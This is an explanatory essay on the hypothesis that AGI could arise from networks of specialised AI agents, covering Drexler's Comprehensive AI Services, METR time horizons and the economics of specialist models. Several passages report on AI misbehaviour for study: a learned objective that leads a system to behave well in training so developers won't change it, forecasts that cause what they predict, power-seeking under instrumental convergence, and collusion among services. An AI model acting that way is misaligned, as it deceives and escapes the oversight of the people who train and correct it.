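# Patchwork AGI: general capability arising from networks of AI agents, and how to make it safe

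## What patchwork AGI means

Patchwork AGI is the hypothesis that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will first appear in a network of AI agents, none of which is generally capable alone. AGI means an AI system able to perform any cognitive task that people can routinely perform. Most writing about AGI describes a monolithic AGI, a single system from one developer. In a patchwork AGI, the network as a whole would have the general capability, much as a hospital can take a patient from diagnosis through surgery to recovery although nobody on its staff could do all of that. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, set out the hypothesis and argued that safety research had neglected it, since most of the field's methods train, test or monitor one system at a time.

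### Agents and the links between them

A model such as Claude or GPT takes in text, produces text and stops. An AI agent is a model running in a loop. Software gives the model a goal, the model writes out an action such as a web search or a piece of code, and the software carries out the action and feeds back the result. This repeats until the model signals that the task is finished. The software around the model is called its scaffold. It supplies the tools, memory and working procedure, so two agents with the same model can have quite different abilities. Agents become specialised even when nobody intends it. Developers usually write a scaffold for one kind of work, and Tomašev and colleagues point out that the domain knowledge and fixed order of reasoning that help with that work can make the agent worse at other things.

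Agents working together need a way to divide the work. An orchestrator is an agent or program that splits a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines the results. A router sends each request to whichever model it judges best or cheapest for it. Agents also need a common way to reach tools and one another, which two standards now provide. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, from 2024, connects agents to tools and data sources in a uniform way. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, from 2025, lets an agent from one company find out what another company's agent can do and hand it a task. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the spread of such standards may matter as much as the growth of individual agents' skills, because a skill that other agents cannot find adds nothing to a network.

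### The hypothesis and its example

The argument for patchwork AGI starts from the uneven abilities of individual AI systems. When Tomašev and colleagues wrote, the same model might reason at doctoral level on a hard problem and then make an embarrassing mistake on an easy one, and nearly all systems failed at long tasks. No single model or agent came close to the full range of human cognitive skills. But different agents had different gaps, so a network could send each task to the member with the most skill or the right tools, and could break the task into smaller pieces when no member was good enough. General intelligence would then arise "primarily as collective intelligence". The network would also escape limits on any one agent, such as the amount of text a model can take in at once. Tomašev and colleagues also argue that specialists will do most jobs more cheaply than a frontier model.

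One example is a financial analysis report. Agent A, the orchestrator, receives the request and asks Agent B, which can search, to collect market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in parsing documents, extracts key figures from the filings, such as revenue and net income. Agent D, which can run code, uses those figures and the market news to work out the trends. Agent A then writes the summary. Together, the four agents can produce an analysis that none of them could have produced alone.

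This example illustrates the mechanism clearly, but it is fairly weak evidence. The four agents differ mostly in their tools. If Agent A had a search engine, a document parser and a place to run code, it may not need the other three, and ordinary agents in late 2026 often have all of these. A stronger example would involve something that one agent cannot simply acquire, such as a database whose owner will not share it or a skill that comes only from special training. A financial report is also only one kind of task, whereas a patchwork AGI would have to do the same across the full range of human cognitive work.

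### The forms it could take

The hypothesis covers several different arrangements. In one, the agents make up a group agent, a collective that outsiders can treat as having goals and beliefs of its own. The idea comes from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, and companies are the usual example. In another, the agents only trade with each other. Each acts on its own incentives and information, prices combine what they know, and the market as a whole can do things that no single trader could. Unlike a group agent, which can pursue a plan, a market can be very capable without anyone in it having one. Tomašev and colleagues expect a mixture, with fully automated firms operating inside larger economies of agents.

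The network doesn't need an orchestrator either. If agents can search directories of other agents and tools, they can ask for or buy the skills they lack. An orchestrator matters more for how quickly general capability arises. Without a better one, general capability might build up slowly as agents gain skills and connections. A new orchestrator that is much better at splitting tasks and choosing agents could bring it about suddenly, with no change to the agents themselves. Developers' pre-release tests would not detect this change, because they test models and no new model need be released.

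Cost affects the pace too. While companies find it expensive and awkward to put agents to work, the network stays sparse. If common standards remove nearly all of that expense and difficulty, Tomašev and colleagues warn of "hyper-adoption", in which the agent economy's complexity grows faster than anyone can build safeguards for it. They worry most about a network that nobody designed as a whole and that people may not immediately recognise as AGI. A developer who assembled a modular AGI on purpose would at least have the opportunity to build in protections.

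The network can also include people, which makes patchwork AGI harder to define. A team of humans and AI systems can already do whatever humans can do, so counting every such team would make the hypothesis trivially true. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish these cases by who is in charge. They accept a network as patchwork AGI "in a weaker sense" if its agents set the objectives and coordinate the work, and hire people only for narrow expert questions or errands in the physical world.

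The distinction between patchwork and monolithic AGI is also blurred when all the agents in a network are copies of a single base model. The paper treats using copies as an advantage, since they should be less likely to work at cross purposes. But a company that runs thousands of copies of its own model under its own orchestrator looks like a patchwork if one counts agents and like a monolith if one counts developers. Any future argument over which kind of AGI came first may depend partly on which of the two people count.

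The best-known precursor of the idea is Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services model of 2019. In August 2025 Gharbawi made a similar case in *The gathering swarm*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog that gave his own views, not the Bank's. He argued mainly from analogy. Ants coordinate by leaving pheromone trails, with no ant directing the work, and no single neuron in a brain is intelligent. He also cited AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for StarCraft II, as an example of specialised agents reaching expert level together. It fits less well, because AlphaStar's many agents trained against each other and a single network played each match. Gharbawi grants that his examples of distributed systems lack the agency and intentionality that general intelligence needs. He treats them as a conceptual foundation, which seems about right. An ant colony can make it believable that a network could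 be intelligent, but it isn't evidence about whether a network will reach general intelligence before a single model does.

### Three claims that come apart

People who discuss patchwork AGI often conflate three claims: that a network of sub-AGI agents (agents that may excel at some tasks but lack general capability) can be generally capable, that such a network will arrive before any single generally capable model, and that safety research should prepare for such a network.

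The claim that a network of agents can be generally capable needs different support from the claim that such a network will arrive before a generally capable single model. The first requires showing that combining agents supplies what each of them lacks. The second also depends on how soon a single model reaches the threshold, because networks might work very well and still get there later. Preparing for patchwork AGI can be worthwhile even then. A moderate chance of an unrecognised AGI is reason enough to do some work on it, and Tomašev and colleagues note that generally capable individual systems may need the same kind of governance once they start to interact. They word their own claim carefully, writing that AGI "may initially emerge" as a patchwork and that the scenario is "highly plausible".

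Later events could most easily undermine the prediction about order, because it rested partly on what individual models could not yet do. As evidence, the December 2025 paper reported that most models had a time horizon below three hours on software engineering tasks.

### What a time horizon measures

The number comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They measured a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person, then found the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, that length was around 50 minutes. The figure for the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

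METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the organisation updates, explains the procedure. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Each model then attempts each task six times, inside a scaffold. Finally METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

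p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the task length at which the chance is one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent with a two-hour horizon also does not have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The comparison is with people new to the project, such as freelancers, who need longer than a colleague who knows the code. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning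 and cybersecurity, and have success criteria that a program can check.

METR also does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could share them out. In METR's sense, the parts of a long task depend on one another, as in debugging a complex system where each repair exposes a new fault. Networks presumably gain least from dividing this kind of work. A rising time horizon therefore shows that single agents are getting better at the tasks least suited to networks, and it gives little information about easily divided work, where networks ought to do well.

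### Progress since December 2025

The three-hour figure was soon out of date. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the measure's inventors, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of four hours and 50 minutes. METR had published that measurement in the same month as the DeepMind paper, but the paper's figure was for "most models", so the two are consistent. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that the update added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones,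 and that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

The trend looks more reliable than any single estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses METR's earlier data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An estimate of 16 hours could therefore mean a true horizon of as little as seven, which is still more than twice the figure in the DeepMind paper. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) questions whether equal multiples of time are equal steps in difficulty. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty for the AI hardly rose between tasks of two minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, so some of the early gains in time horizon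 required little improvement in ability. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose almost linearly with the logarithm of task length, which suggests that the more recent gains required greater improvement.

The argument that single agents cannot handle long tasks, then, largely no longer holds for software, but the evidence for general capability is weaker. METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgement, and models did much worse on them. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, Newsroom America reported. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's own capabilities index, met the standard the group expects of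 an employee. METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up on checkable tasks but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

No single model has reached AGI, though single models have improved a lot. Their progress also helps networks, since an agent that can manage longer tasks is a better member of a team, but it changes what a network would have to contribute. In 2025, the case for networks could rest on single models' short tasks and scattered skills. The clearest remaining weakness is judgement on open-ended work, and a network can make up for that only if some member has the judgement that the others lack. If the leading models all fall short in the same way, adding more of them may not help much. The obvious remedy would be to hire people for their judgement, but those people would then come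 close to directing the work, which even the weaker form of patchwork AGI leaves to the agents.

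## Comprehensive AI services, the earlier version of the idea

The Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) model comes from Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The report came out a month before OpenAI's GPT-2, when most AI systems did one thing, such as translating text or playing Go. Much of the writing on AI risk at the time described a single AGI agent that would improve its own design until it far exceeded human intelligence, then use that intelligence to pursue its goals. Drexler thought a collection of specialised services could do everything useful that such an agent could, and would probably do it sooner.

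CAIS and patchwork AGI share two claims: limited parts can add up to general capability, and this can happen before any single system is general. But Drexler's services do not have to be agents, and he expected people to design and supervise the combinations, whereas a patchwork AGI might form without anyone planning it.

### Services that build other services

Drexler defines a service as a task that a system performs for a client, either a person or another program. Translation is a service. Large services call on smaller ones, as when a voice assistant uses a speech recognition service. The definition leaves open how a system works, so one service might be a simple function and another an agent that drives a car.

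Nobody could build a service in advance for every possible task, so CAIS includes services that develop new services. Drexler equates general intelligence with this open-ended ability to gain new capabilities. In his EA Global talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he said that the comprehensiveness of the services in CAIS fills the role of generality in AGI. If a hospital wanted a program to read a new kind of scan, for example, one service would work out what the hospital needs, and others would propose designs and then train and test them. Another would monitor the finished program and collect its errors for the next version.

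AI research consists of tasks like these. Drexler argued that advances in AI will let people automate every human task, bit by bit, including the parts of AI research that people still do. Advances in AI will therefore speed up AI research, including the research that leads to further advances. He pointed to early signs from 2017, when researchers used reinforcement learning, which trains a system through trial, error and reward, to discover better network designs and training algorithms. This process would be recursive, but no system would have to rewrite itself. One service would build a better one, which developers could test before releasing it. People would gradually do less of the technical work and more of the describing and judging.

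Most of the argument rests on the first step, which Drexler says is an assumption. That step also leaves open how quickly the work would be automated. METR found that models do much worse on research tasks that require judgement, which suggests that people could still be doing some parts of the work long after others have been automated.

The collection also needs a way to send each task to a suitable service. Drexler suggested representing tasks and services as vectors, long lists of numbers, in a shared space where similar items lie close together. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors,

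cos(q, k) = (q · k) / (|q| |k|)

where q stands for the task and k for a service. The value is close to 1 for a good match and usually close to 0 for unrelated items, so the system would choose the service with the highest value. Each service covers a patch of this space, like a tile on a floor. When a task falls into a gap between tiles, a slower and more expensive service trains a new system to handle it. If that doesn't work either, a broader research service looks for new designs, training methods and data.

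In this picture, the collection of services can be superintelligent even though none of them is a general agent. Each service outperforms people at its own task, and the services that build other services keep extending the range of tasks covered. The picture is least convincing for jobs that nobody has yet divided into suitable tasks, because a task must be defined before it can be matched to a service.

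### Why bounded tasks need no lasting goals

Drexler also addressed the argument that highly capable AI would tend to seek power. An agent with almost any final goal has a reason to survive, gain resources and become more intelligent, because these help it achieve that goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. Drexler accepted the argument for agents whose goals concern the indefinite future, but most services have no such goal. A translation system, for example, is finished once it has translated the sentence it was given, and acquiring more computers next year would not help it do that.

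He argued that greater intelligence would not change this, citing Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal. A very intelligent system can therefore have a very small goal. An excellent AI translator might need to know a lot of chemistry, history and psychology, but it would apply all of that knowledge to the text it was translating. Developers who optimise a service for speed and cost would also remove computation that doesn't help with the task, so Drexler expected such components to have no spare capacity for planning world domination.

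Drexler saw no reason why the collection as a whole must behave like one agent with lasting goals, though it might. Services can compete or criticise one another's proposals, and there is no standard way to add up the preferences of separate agents. He compared the collection to the world economy, in which local incentives lead to growth and the accumulation of resources although the economy has no will of its own. This comparison shows only that a collection of services can avoid becoming an agent, not that it will. Drexler conceded this, writing that there is no bright line between agents and non-agents, and that linked services might develop risky agent-like behaviour that nobody intended.

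How developers link the services makes a difference here, which is easier to see in a diagram. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, drew CAIS and several other proposals in a common notation. Squares stand for decisions, diamonds for the quantity that a decision-maker tries to maximise (its utility), and arrows for causal influence. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what information it can use. In the CAIS diagram every service has its own decisions and its own utility, and the output of one service can be the input of another. Their examples of services include a world model, a planner and a decision-maker, which could form a chain:

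forecast from the world model → plan from the planner → choice by the decision-maker

A service has an incentive to influence something only if a path of arrows runs from its decision, through that thing, to its own utility. Scoring the world model against past records creates no such path through the planner's behaviour, but scoring it on what happens after the planner has used its forecast does. The world model can then score well by making forecasts that cause what they predict. Everitt and colleagues describe this problem in a single system that predicts share prices. If investors trust the system enough, its forecast that a company's shares will become worthless could bankrupt the company, making the forecast correct. Keeping each task small would not prevent this, because the incentive comes from the way developers score the service.

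### The forecast and the advice

CAIS is both a forecast and a recommendation. Drexler forecast that people would keep automating AI research, and that AI services would cover more and more tasks and reach a superintelligent level before AGI agents did. He thought AGI agents were also likely to be built unless someone actively prevented it, because so many people wanted to build one, and that advanced services would make this easier. But he expected such agents to add little practical value and to arrive in a world that already had powerful AI services for advice and security.

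He advised keeping tasks bounded, separating the systems that develop AI from the products they make, and having independent services check one another. He also wanted safety researchers to study which combinations of services could become dangerous and to train models that predict what people would approve of.

The advice could be good even if the forecast was wrong, but it would be harder to follow. Drexler expected developers to accept it readily because it matched what they already did, and that reason would no longer hold if the market shifted to general agents.

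### The case for integrated agents

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler over several months, thought the market would. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) he agreed that AI services might replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. But he thought more powerful services would be harder to make safe, while weaker ones would be harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

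Ngo argued that many complex tasks do not divide cleanly into subtasks. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it. He could not see how a service that understood the ideas would pass that impression to a service that wrote essays. He did not object to modular AI as such, but he thought that modules with roles people could specify and understand would lose to modules that had learned in training how to work together. He added that people use the same mental faculties for most tasks, so it might be more efficient to build those faculties once, in one system.

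Drexler's report already contained a partial reply. He accepted that training could shape everything inside a service, and he expected services to share what they had learned. For example, a self-driving car rarely meets a child chasing a ball on the road, but it could use a component that had learned about children from playgrounds, where they chase balls all the time. But he saw little benefit in merging fields as distant as organic chemistry and customer relations. Ngo's argument has held up better on this point, since language models now learn about both in the same training run.

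Ngo also questioned how CAIS would coordinate its services. An overseer that could combine them for any task would need a broad understanding of the world and would have to follow plans over long periods, so it would look much like the agent that CAIS was meant to make unnecessary. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services too, which leaves them disagreeing about whether a divided overseer could compete with a unified one. Current practice partly supports Ngo, because the orchestrator in an agent system is often a general model with wide freedom to split up the work.

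They also disagreed about whether people would stay in charge. Ngo argued that if a chief executive can't improve on an AI system's strategic advice, the company has no reason to keep the executive. The services might then merge into one system with an unlimited goal, such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler replied that speed matters most in tactical decisions, as in missile defence or financial trading, while strategic decisions usually leave time to think. He added that a system that can make excellent decisions can also offer people excellent options. Drexler seems right about speed, but an executive who accepts every recommendation isn't exercising much control. Although they disagreed about how likely such a merged system was, Ngo reports that Drexler agreed it would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

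Ngo also doubted the research advice. He expected unified agents to overtake the services eventually, and thought them much more likely to cause a catastrophe. A small reduction in the risk from agents could therefore matter more than a large reduction in the risk from services. For illustration, cutting a 50% risk by a tenth lowers the total by five percentage points, while cutting a 5% risk by nine tenths lowers it by four and a half. The comparison supports his view only if the two kinds of work are about equally hard. Drexler answered that superintelligent services could by then help to control such agents. This depends on people having built the defensive services in time, and Ngo had little confidence in the global coordination needed to hold unified agents back.

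Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, had made a related case for agents in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI only computes, and a person approves and carries out every action. Branwen argues that agents trained with reinforcement learning will be both more intelligent and more useful than tools, because they act for themselves and learn how to learn. Even working out an answer involves choices, such as what to look up or which method to try, and a system can get better at making these choices with practice.

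CAIS is only partly open to this objection. Drexler's services include agents, and he expected developers to build some of them with reinforcement learning. He wanted to avoid open-ended goals, but an agent can act quickly and choose its own methods even when its task is short and limited. Branwen's argument applies more strongly to human approval, which slows the work at every step. The evidence since then is mixed. Language models gained most of their knowledge by predicting existing text, which requires no action in the world, but developers then gave them tools and used reinforcement learning to make them better agents.

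### Goals that a service might learn

A bounded task also does not guarantee a bounded goal. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization* that training can produce a network with its own objective. Training selects for good results but doesn't determine the reasoning behind them, so a network might learn a different objective that happens to give good results in training. For example, a scheduling service might learn to fill people's calendars because the best schedules in its training data were always full. Once in use, it might book meetings that nobody wants. Hubinger and colleagues were especially concerned about a system that understands it is in training and behaves well so that its developers won't change its objective.

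Drexler's point about spare computation doesn't answer this, since the wrong objective helps the network perform well during training and may require no extra computation. Short tasks are a better defence. According to Hubinger and colleagues, this kind of deception requires an objective that extends beyond the current round of training, so a service whose objective covered only the current sentence would gain nothing by waiting. But the objective that the network learns may not have the limits that developers set for the task. Drexler also proposed having other services check its work, and argued that collusion would be difficult among a diverse group of them.

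### The forecast against events

The forecast was most clearly wrong about where general ability would come from. In 2019 Drexler found it difficult to imagine what it would mean for a single system to generalise across the whole range of human knowledge. He also thought it implausible that training one system by reinforcement would be the best way to get both witty conversation and skilful driving. Language models then learned to translate, write code and discuss the law from one large body of text. This counts against his broader expectation, but it doesn't directly refute his claim about reinforcement, because the models' initial training relied on prediction instead.

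Drexler acknowledged much of this in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. He wrote that he had envisioned specialised systems providing specialised services, but that one general technology, the language model, could provide many. He conceded that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. In 2019 he had argued that packing every ability into one agent would add complexity for no benefit, and he now considered that argument significantly weaker, though not defeated. He was somewhat reassured that the models had learned so much about the world with little or no learning through action, but he warned that a model able to imitate many kinds of people could readily act out the worst kinds of agent behaviour.

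He still thought that his abstract model fitted reality quite well, and on several points it does. Companies sell general models as services that take a request and return a result. Users mostly get a fixed version that the developer has tested, while training continues separately, much as Drexler described. Developers adapt the models to particular roles with instructions and further training, and combine them with tools and other models into agent systems. AI also does part of AI research, though not yet all of it.

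Drexler's forecast succeeded partly because "service" is such a broad term. Ngo worried in 2019 that Drexler had replaced the fuzzy concept of AGI with an equally fuzzy concept of a service. The word covers even a general model that answers requests over the internet, and it is hard to think of a commercial AI product that it would exclude. The forecast's claims about bounded tasks, and about whether comprehensive services or AGI agents would come first, were easier to prove wrong. Tasks are still bounded, but much more loosely. Translating a sentence takes moments, while leading agents now complete software tasks that would take a skilled person many hours. The order is undecided because neither fully comprehensive services nor AGI agents exist yet. The two have advanced together, often as the same model in different scaffolds.

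The patchwork AGI hypothesis could be wrong in the same way. Drexler reasoned from the narrow networks of the 2010s, and Tomašev and colleagues from the uneven models of 2025. Both arguments depend on the gaps in individual systems lasting long enough for combinations of systems to fill them, and in Drexler's case larger general models filled many of them first. His later view suggests how a network could still matter. He concluded in 2023 that general ability makes specialists easier to produce, so a network could consist of versions of one general model, each adapted to a different role. Whether companies would pay for such a network depends on how much better or cheaper the adapted versions are than the original model.

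## Whether economics favours specialised or general models

Tomašev and colleagues expect business demand to produce many specialised agents, because a frontier model costs too much for most tasks and a cheaper one is often good enough. AGI would then be a "state of affairs", a mature economy of agents in which people mainly coordinate and check the work.

Séb Krier, who co-wrote the paper, describes this economy more fully in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, an essay he wrote in a personal capacity. He expects ever larger training runs to continue, but thinks the cost of running a model will decide where companies use it. He expects them to compress general models into cheaper versions for particular jobs, producing a "vast ecology" of agents derived from a few original models. In *AGI considered as a collection of complex "things"* (2025), he complained that debates about AGI concentrate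 on research and neglect what customers want and can afford. Krier (2025) also noted that a single genius model would be limited by cost and by how much text it can take in. The limit on text matters less now. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, a 2026 report from a company that sells monitoring software, found that the largest limits had grown from 128,000 tokens (word fragments) to two million in two years, and that most teams used far less.

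Krier's account supports the idea of a network better than it supports patchwork AGI. If a specialist is a compressed version of a general model, the general model came first and could probably do the same job at a higher price. Such specialists make existing abilities cheaper but don't give the network abilities that no single model has.

### The case for small models

Belcak and colleagues made a detailed economic case for specialised models in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025). They call a model small if it can run on an ordinary consumer device fast enough for one user. In 2025 that included most models with fewer than ten billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The paper gives a contact address at the chipmaker NVIDIA and cites NVIDIA's own small models as evidence. NVIDIA's chips run models of every size, so its commercial interest in the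 answer isn't obvious.

The argument is that a scaffold tends to send a model the same few kinds of request, such as extracting the date from an invoice, and needs the answers in a fixed format. This work doesn't need a large model's knowledge of poetry or medieval history. Belcak and colleagues estimate that a model with seven billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. Small models are also cheap to fine-tune, meaning to train further on examples of one task. This takes a few hours on a graphics processor, so a developer can fix a fault overnight.

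They also set out a procedure for replacing a large model:

1. The developer records the agent's requests and the model's answers, leaving out conversations with users.
2. The developer removes private data. Between 10,000 and 100,000 examples are usually enough.
3. A clustering algorithm groups similar requests to find the tasks that recur.
4. The developer chooses a small model for each task, considering its skills, licence and memory needs.
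5. The developer fine-tunes it on the recorded examples, sometimes by training it to copy the large model's answers.
6. The developer retrains the small models and the router as the work changes.

Belcak and colleagues estimated the share of requests that small models could take over in three open-source agents: 60% in MetaGPT, which imitates a software company; 40% in Open Operator, which automates office workflows; and 70% in Cradle, which operates a computer through its screen. They based these estimates on their judgement of what each agent does, and did not test them by replacing the models. Large models would still do the hardest work, such as planning, debugging and handling unfamiliar errors, which an AGI would most need to do well.

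Belcak and colleagues consider the objection that a large model understands language better than a small one, even on a narrow task. They reply that fine-tuning can close the gap and that agents break problems into pieces too simple for the difference to matter. This reply works only if problems divide cleanly, and Richard Ngo doubted that they do in his comments on Drexler's services. Belcak and colleagues are less sure about economies of scale. A provider can keep a general model busy with requests from thousands of customers, while a specialised model's hardware may sit idle much of the day, and its owner also has to pay people to maintain it. They accept that these costs could cancel the saving in some cases.

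### When a specialist pays for itself

The trade-off comes down to a simple rule. Let F be the fixed cost of making a specialist, g the price per call of the general model and s the price per call of the specialist. The specialist pays for itself after N calls, where

N = F / (g − s)

If F is $20,000, g is 0.5 cents and s is 0.1 cents, the specialist saves 0.4 cents per call and breaks even after five million calls. A large online shop makes that many calls in a week, but a small law firm would take centuries. If g then falls tenfold to 0.05 cents and s stays the same, the general model is cheaper per call, so the specialist never pays for itself.

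F includes testing as well as training. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) advises teams to test each model in the application where they will use it and to count the testing as a cost. It also warns that a cheap model can be unusable because its provider limits how many requests it will accept. The value of g should be the price of the cheapest general model that does the job well enough, which may be far below the price of the best one.

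How soon a specialised model recovers its cost depends on which general model it replaces. In costs published with *DrugTargetWorld* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that do science, a run cost $4.14 with Claude Opus 5 but only 26 cents with Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller general model. Qwen3-Coder 30B, an open model that the researchers ran themselves, cost about five cents. A hypothetical specialist that costs $20,000 to make and five cents a run, and does the work equally well, would break even after about 4,900 runs against Opus but almost 100,000 against Haiku. Smaller models aren't always cheaper to run. Qwen3 8B cost about 22 cents a run, four times as much as Qwen3-Coder 30B, because it read and wrote far more text.

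### Falling prices

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, cites two estimates of how fast the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen since 2023, one of five to ten times a year and the other averaging 13 times a year. Some of this fall comes from competition between providers. The report estimates that the underlying cost of computation falls at least four times a year, because hardware improves by about 1.5 times and algorithms by about three.

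These trends don't simply favour general models, because they also make specialists cheaper to run. But they make it harder to recover a fixed cost. Suppose g and s both fall by a factor of a every year. The saving per call shrinks at the same rate, so a specialist that handles r calls a year saves a limited amount over its whole life, however long it runs:

total saving = r(g − s) / ln a

The total covers F only if r is at least N × ln a, where N is the break-even number at today's prices. In the example above, if prices fall fourfold a year, the specialist must handle about 6.9 million calls a year, or 19,000 a day. If prices fall tenfold a year, it must handle about 11.5 million a year. A specialist that handles fewer calls never recovers its cost, even ignoring upkeep. If the owner has bought hardware, so that s stays fixed, a fourfold annual fall would make the general model as cheap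 as the specialist in about 14 months.

Tomašev and colleagues concede that frontier models may become much cheaper, but suggest that custom models could still cost slightly less. A saving that small might not be enough, since N grows as g and s get closer.

General models can also become cheaper on the repetitive work that Belcak and colleagues have in mind. When many requests begin with the same instructions, the provider can process that text once and reuse the result, which is called caching. Anthropic and OpenAI charge roughly a tenth of the usual price for cached text, according to *Agentic-imodels* (2026). If repeated text accounts for 80% of a 0.5-cent call, caching reduces the price to 0.14 cents and raises the break-even point from five million calls to 50 million. However, Datadog found that only 28% of its customers' calls to models that support caching used it, even though standing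 instructions made up 69% of their input.

There could still be plenty of demand for specialists as general models get cheaper, if the hardest work needs ever larger models. Genewein and colleagues raise this possibility, especially for contests such as cyber-defence, where attackers and defenders both have reason to buy the best model available. In that case g would stay high for demanding work even as the price of ordinary work fell sharply.

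### The cost of mistakes

The break-even rule assumes that both models do equally good work. If they don't, and a mistake costs L to put right, the saving per call becomes

(g − s) − (e_s − e_g)L

where e_s and e_g are the error rates of the specialist and the general model. With L at one dollar, which pays for a minute or two of someone's time, one extra mistake in every 250 calls cancels the whole 0.4-cent saving. A specialist that makes fewer mistakes gains in the same way and could be worth having even if it costs more to run.

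People who build agents seem to care more about avoiding mistakes than about price. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the makers of 86 agents in use or on trial between April and November 2025. Teams said the cost of running a model was negligible compared with the cost of the experts whose work it supported, such as doctors and senior engineers. They usually tried the most powerful models they could get and kept whichever worked best.

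### What developers choose

Seventeen of the 20 teams used closed models, which only the developer or its partners can run, and ten named leading models of the time from Anthropic or OpenAI. Fourteen did no fine-tuning. Teams said fine-tuning took a lot of work and they had to repeat it whenever the underlying model changed. Two said general models already met their needs. One exception fits the break-even rule well. A team with a very large volume of infrastructure maintenance fine-tuned an open model and ran it on processors the company already owned.

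Usage data from a much larger group of developers suggests the same thing. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models. Closed models handled about 70% of the tokens over the year to November 2025. Among open models, those with fewer than 15 billion parameters lost share to larger ones. But companies often run small models on their own machines, where OpenRouter can't count the tokens, so total use of small models may still have grown.

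Across the models on OpenRouter, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more usage. This figure comes from comparing different models, so it doesn't show what would happen if one model became cheaper. Still, such a weak relationship is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers mainly look for the cheapest specialised model that is good enough.

By March 2026 more than 70% of the organisations in Datadog's data used three or more models. Many of these were different brands or generations of general model, so the figure is weaker evidence for Krier's ecology than it first appears. GPT-4o, released in 2024, was still the most common model in the requests Datadog examined, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 remained about as widely used as its successor. Some of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed combined language models with specialised models for chemistry or speech, while others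 kept an old model running because its replacement had broken their prompts. All of this data predates the leading models of late 2026, which are more capable and vary more in price.

### Routing

A router lets a company use cheap models without giving up expensive ones. If it sends a share x of requests to the specialist and itself costs c per request, the average price is

c + xs + (1 − x)g

With the earlier prices and a router that costs almost nothing, sending 40% of requests to the specialist lowers the average cost per request from 0.5 cents to 0.34, and sending 70% lowers it to 0.22. These are the lowest and highest shares Belcak and colleagues estimated for their three agents, so even on their figures the general model would account for most of the remaining cost.

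It is hard to tell which requests are easy. If a router sends a hard request to a weak model, the mistake can cost more than the call saves, and developers have to keep testing the router as models change. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed sent simple subtasks to smaller models and complex reasoning to powerful ones. Datadog recommends the same approach, using light models to extract and label information and frontier models to put it together. This suggests that companies find routing useful, but neither source measures how much it saves.

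Routing between general models has other benefits, such as a backup when one provider is overloaded. It needn't involve specialists at all.

### How deep the specialisation goes

Genewein and colleagues describe specialisation in today's groups of agents as "often superficial". Developers typically give copies of one general model different instructions, and the group gains speed because the copies work in parallel. In one experiment in *Symphony-Coord* (2026), a paper about routing, for example, the router chose among five agents that were all the same DeepSeek model with different prompts. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether specialisation will remain superficial.

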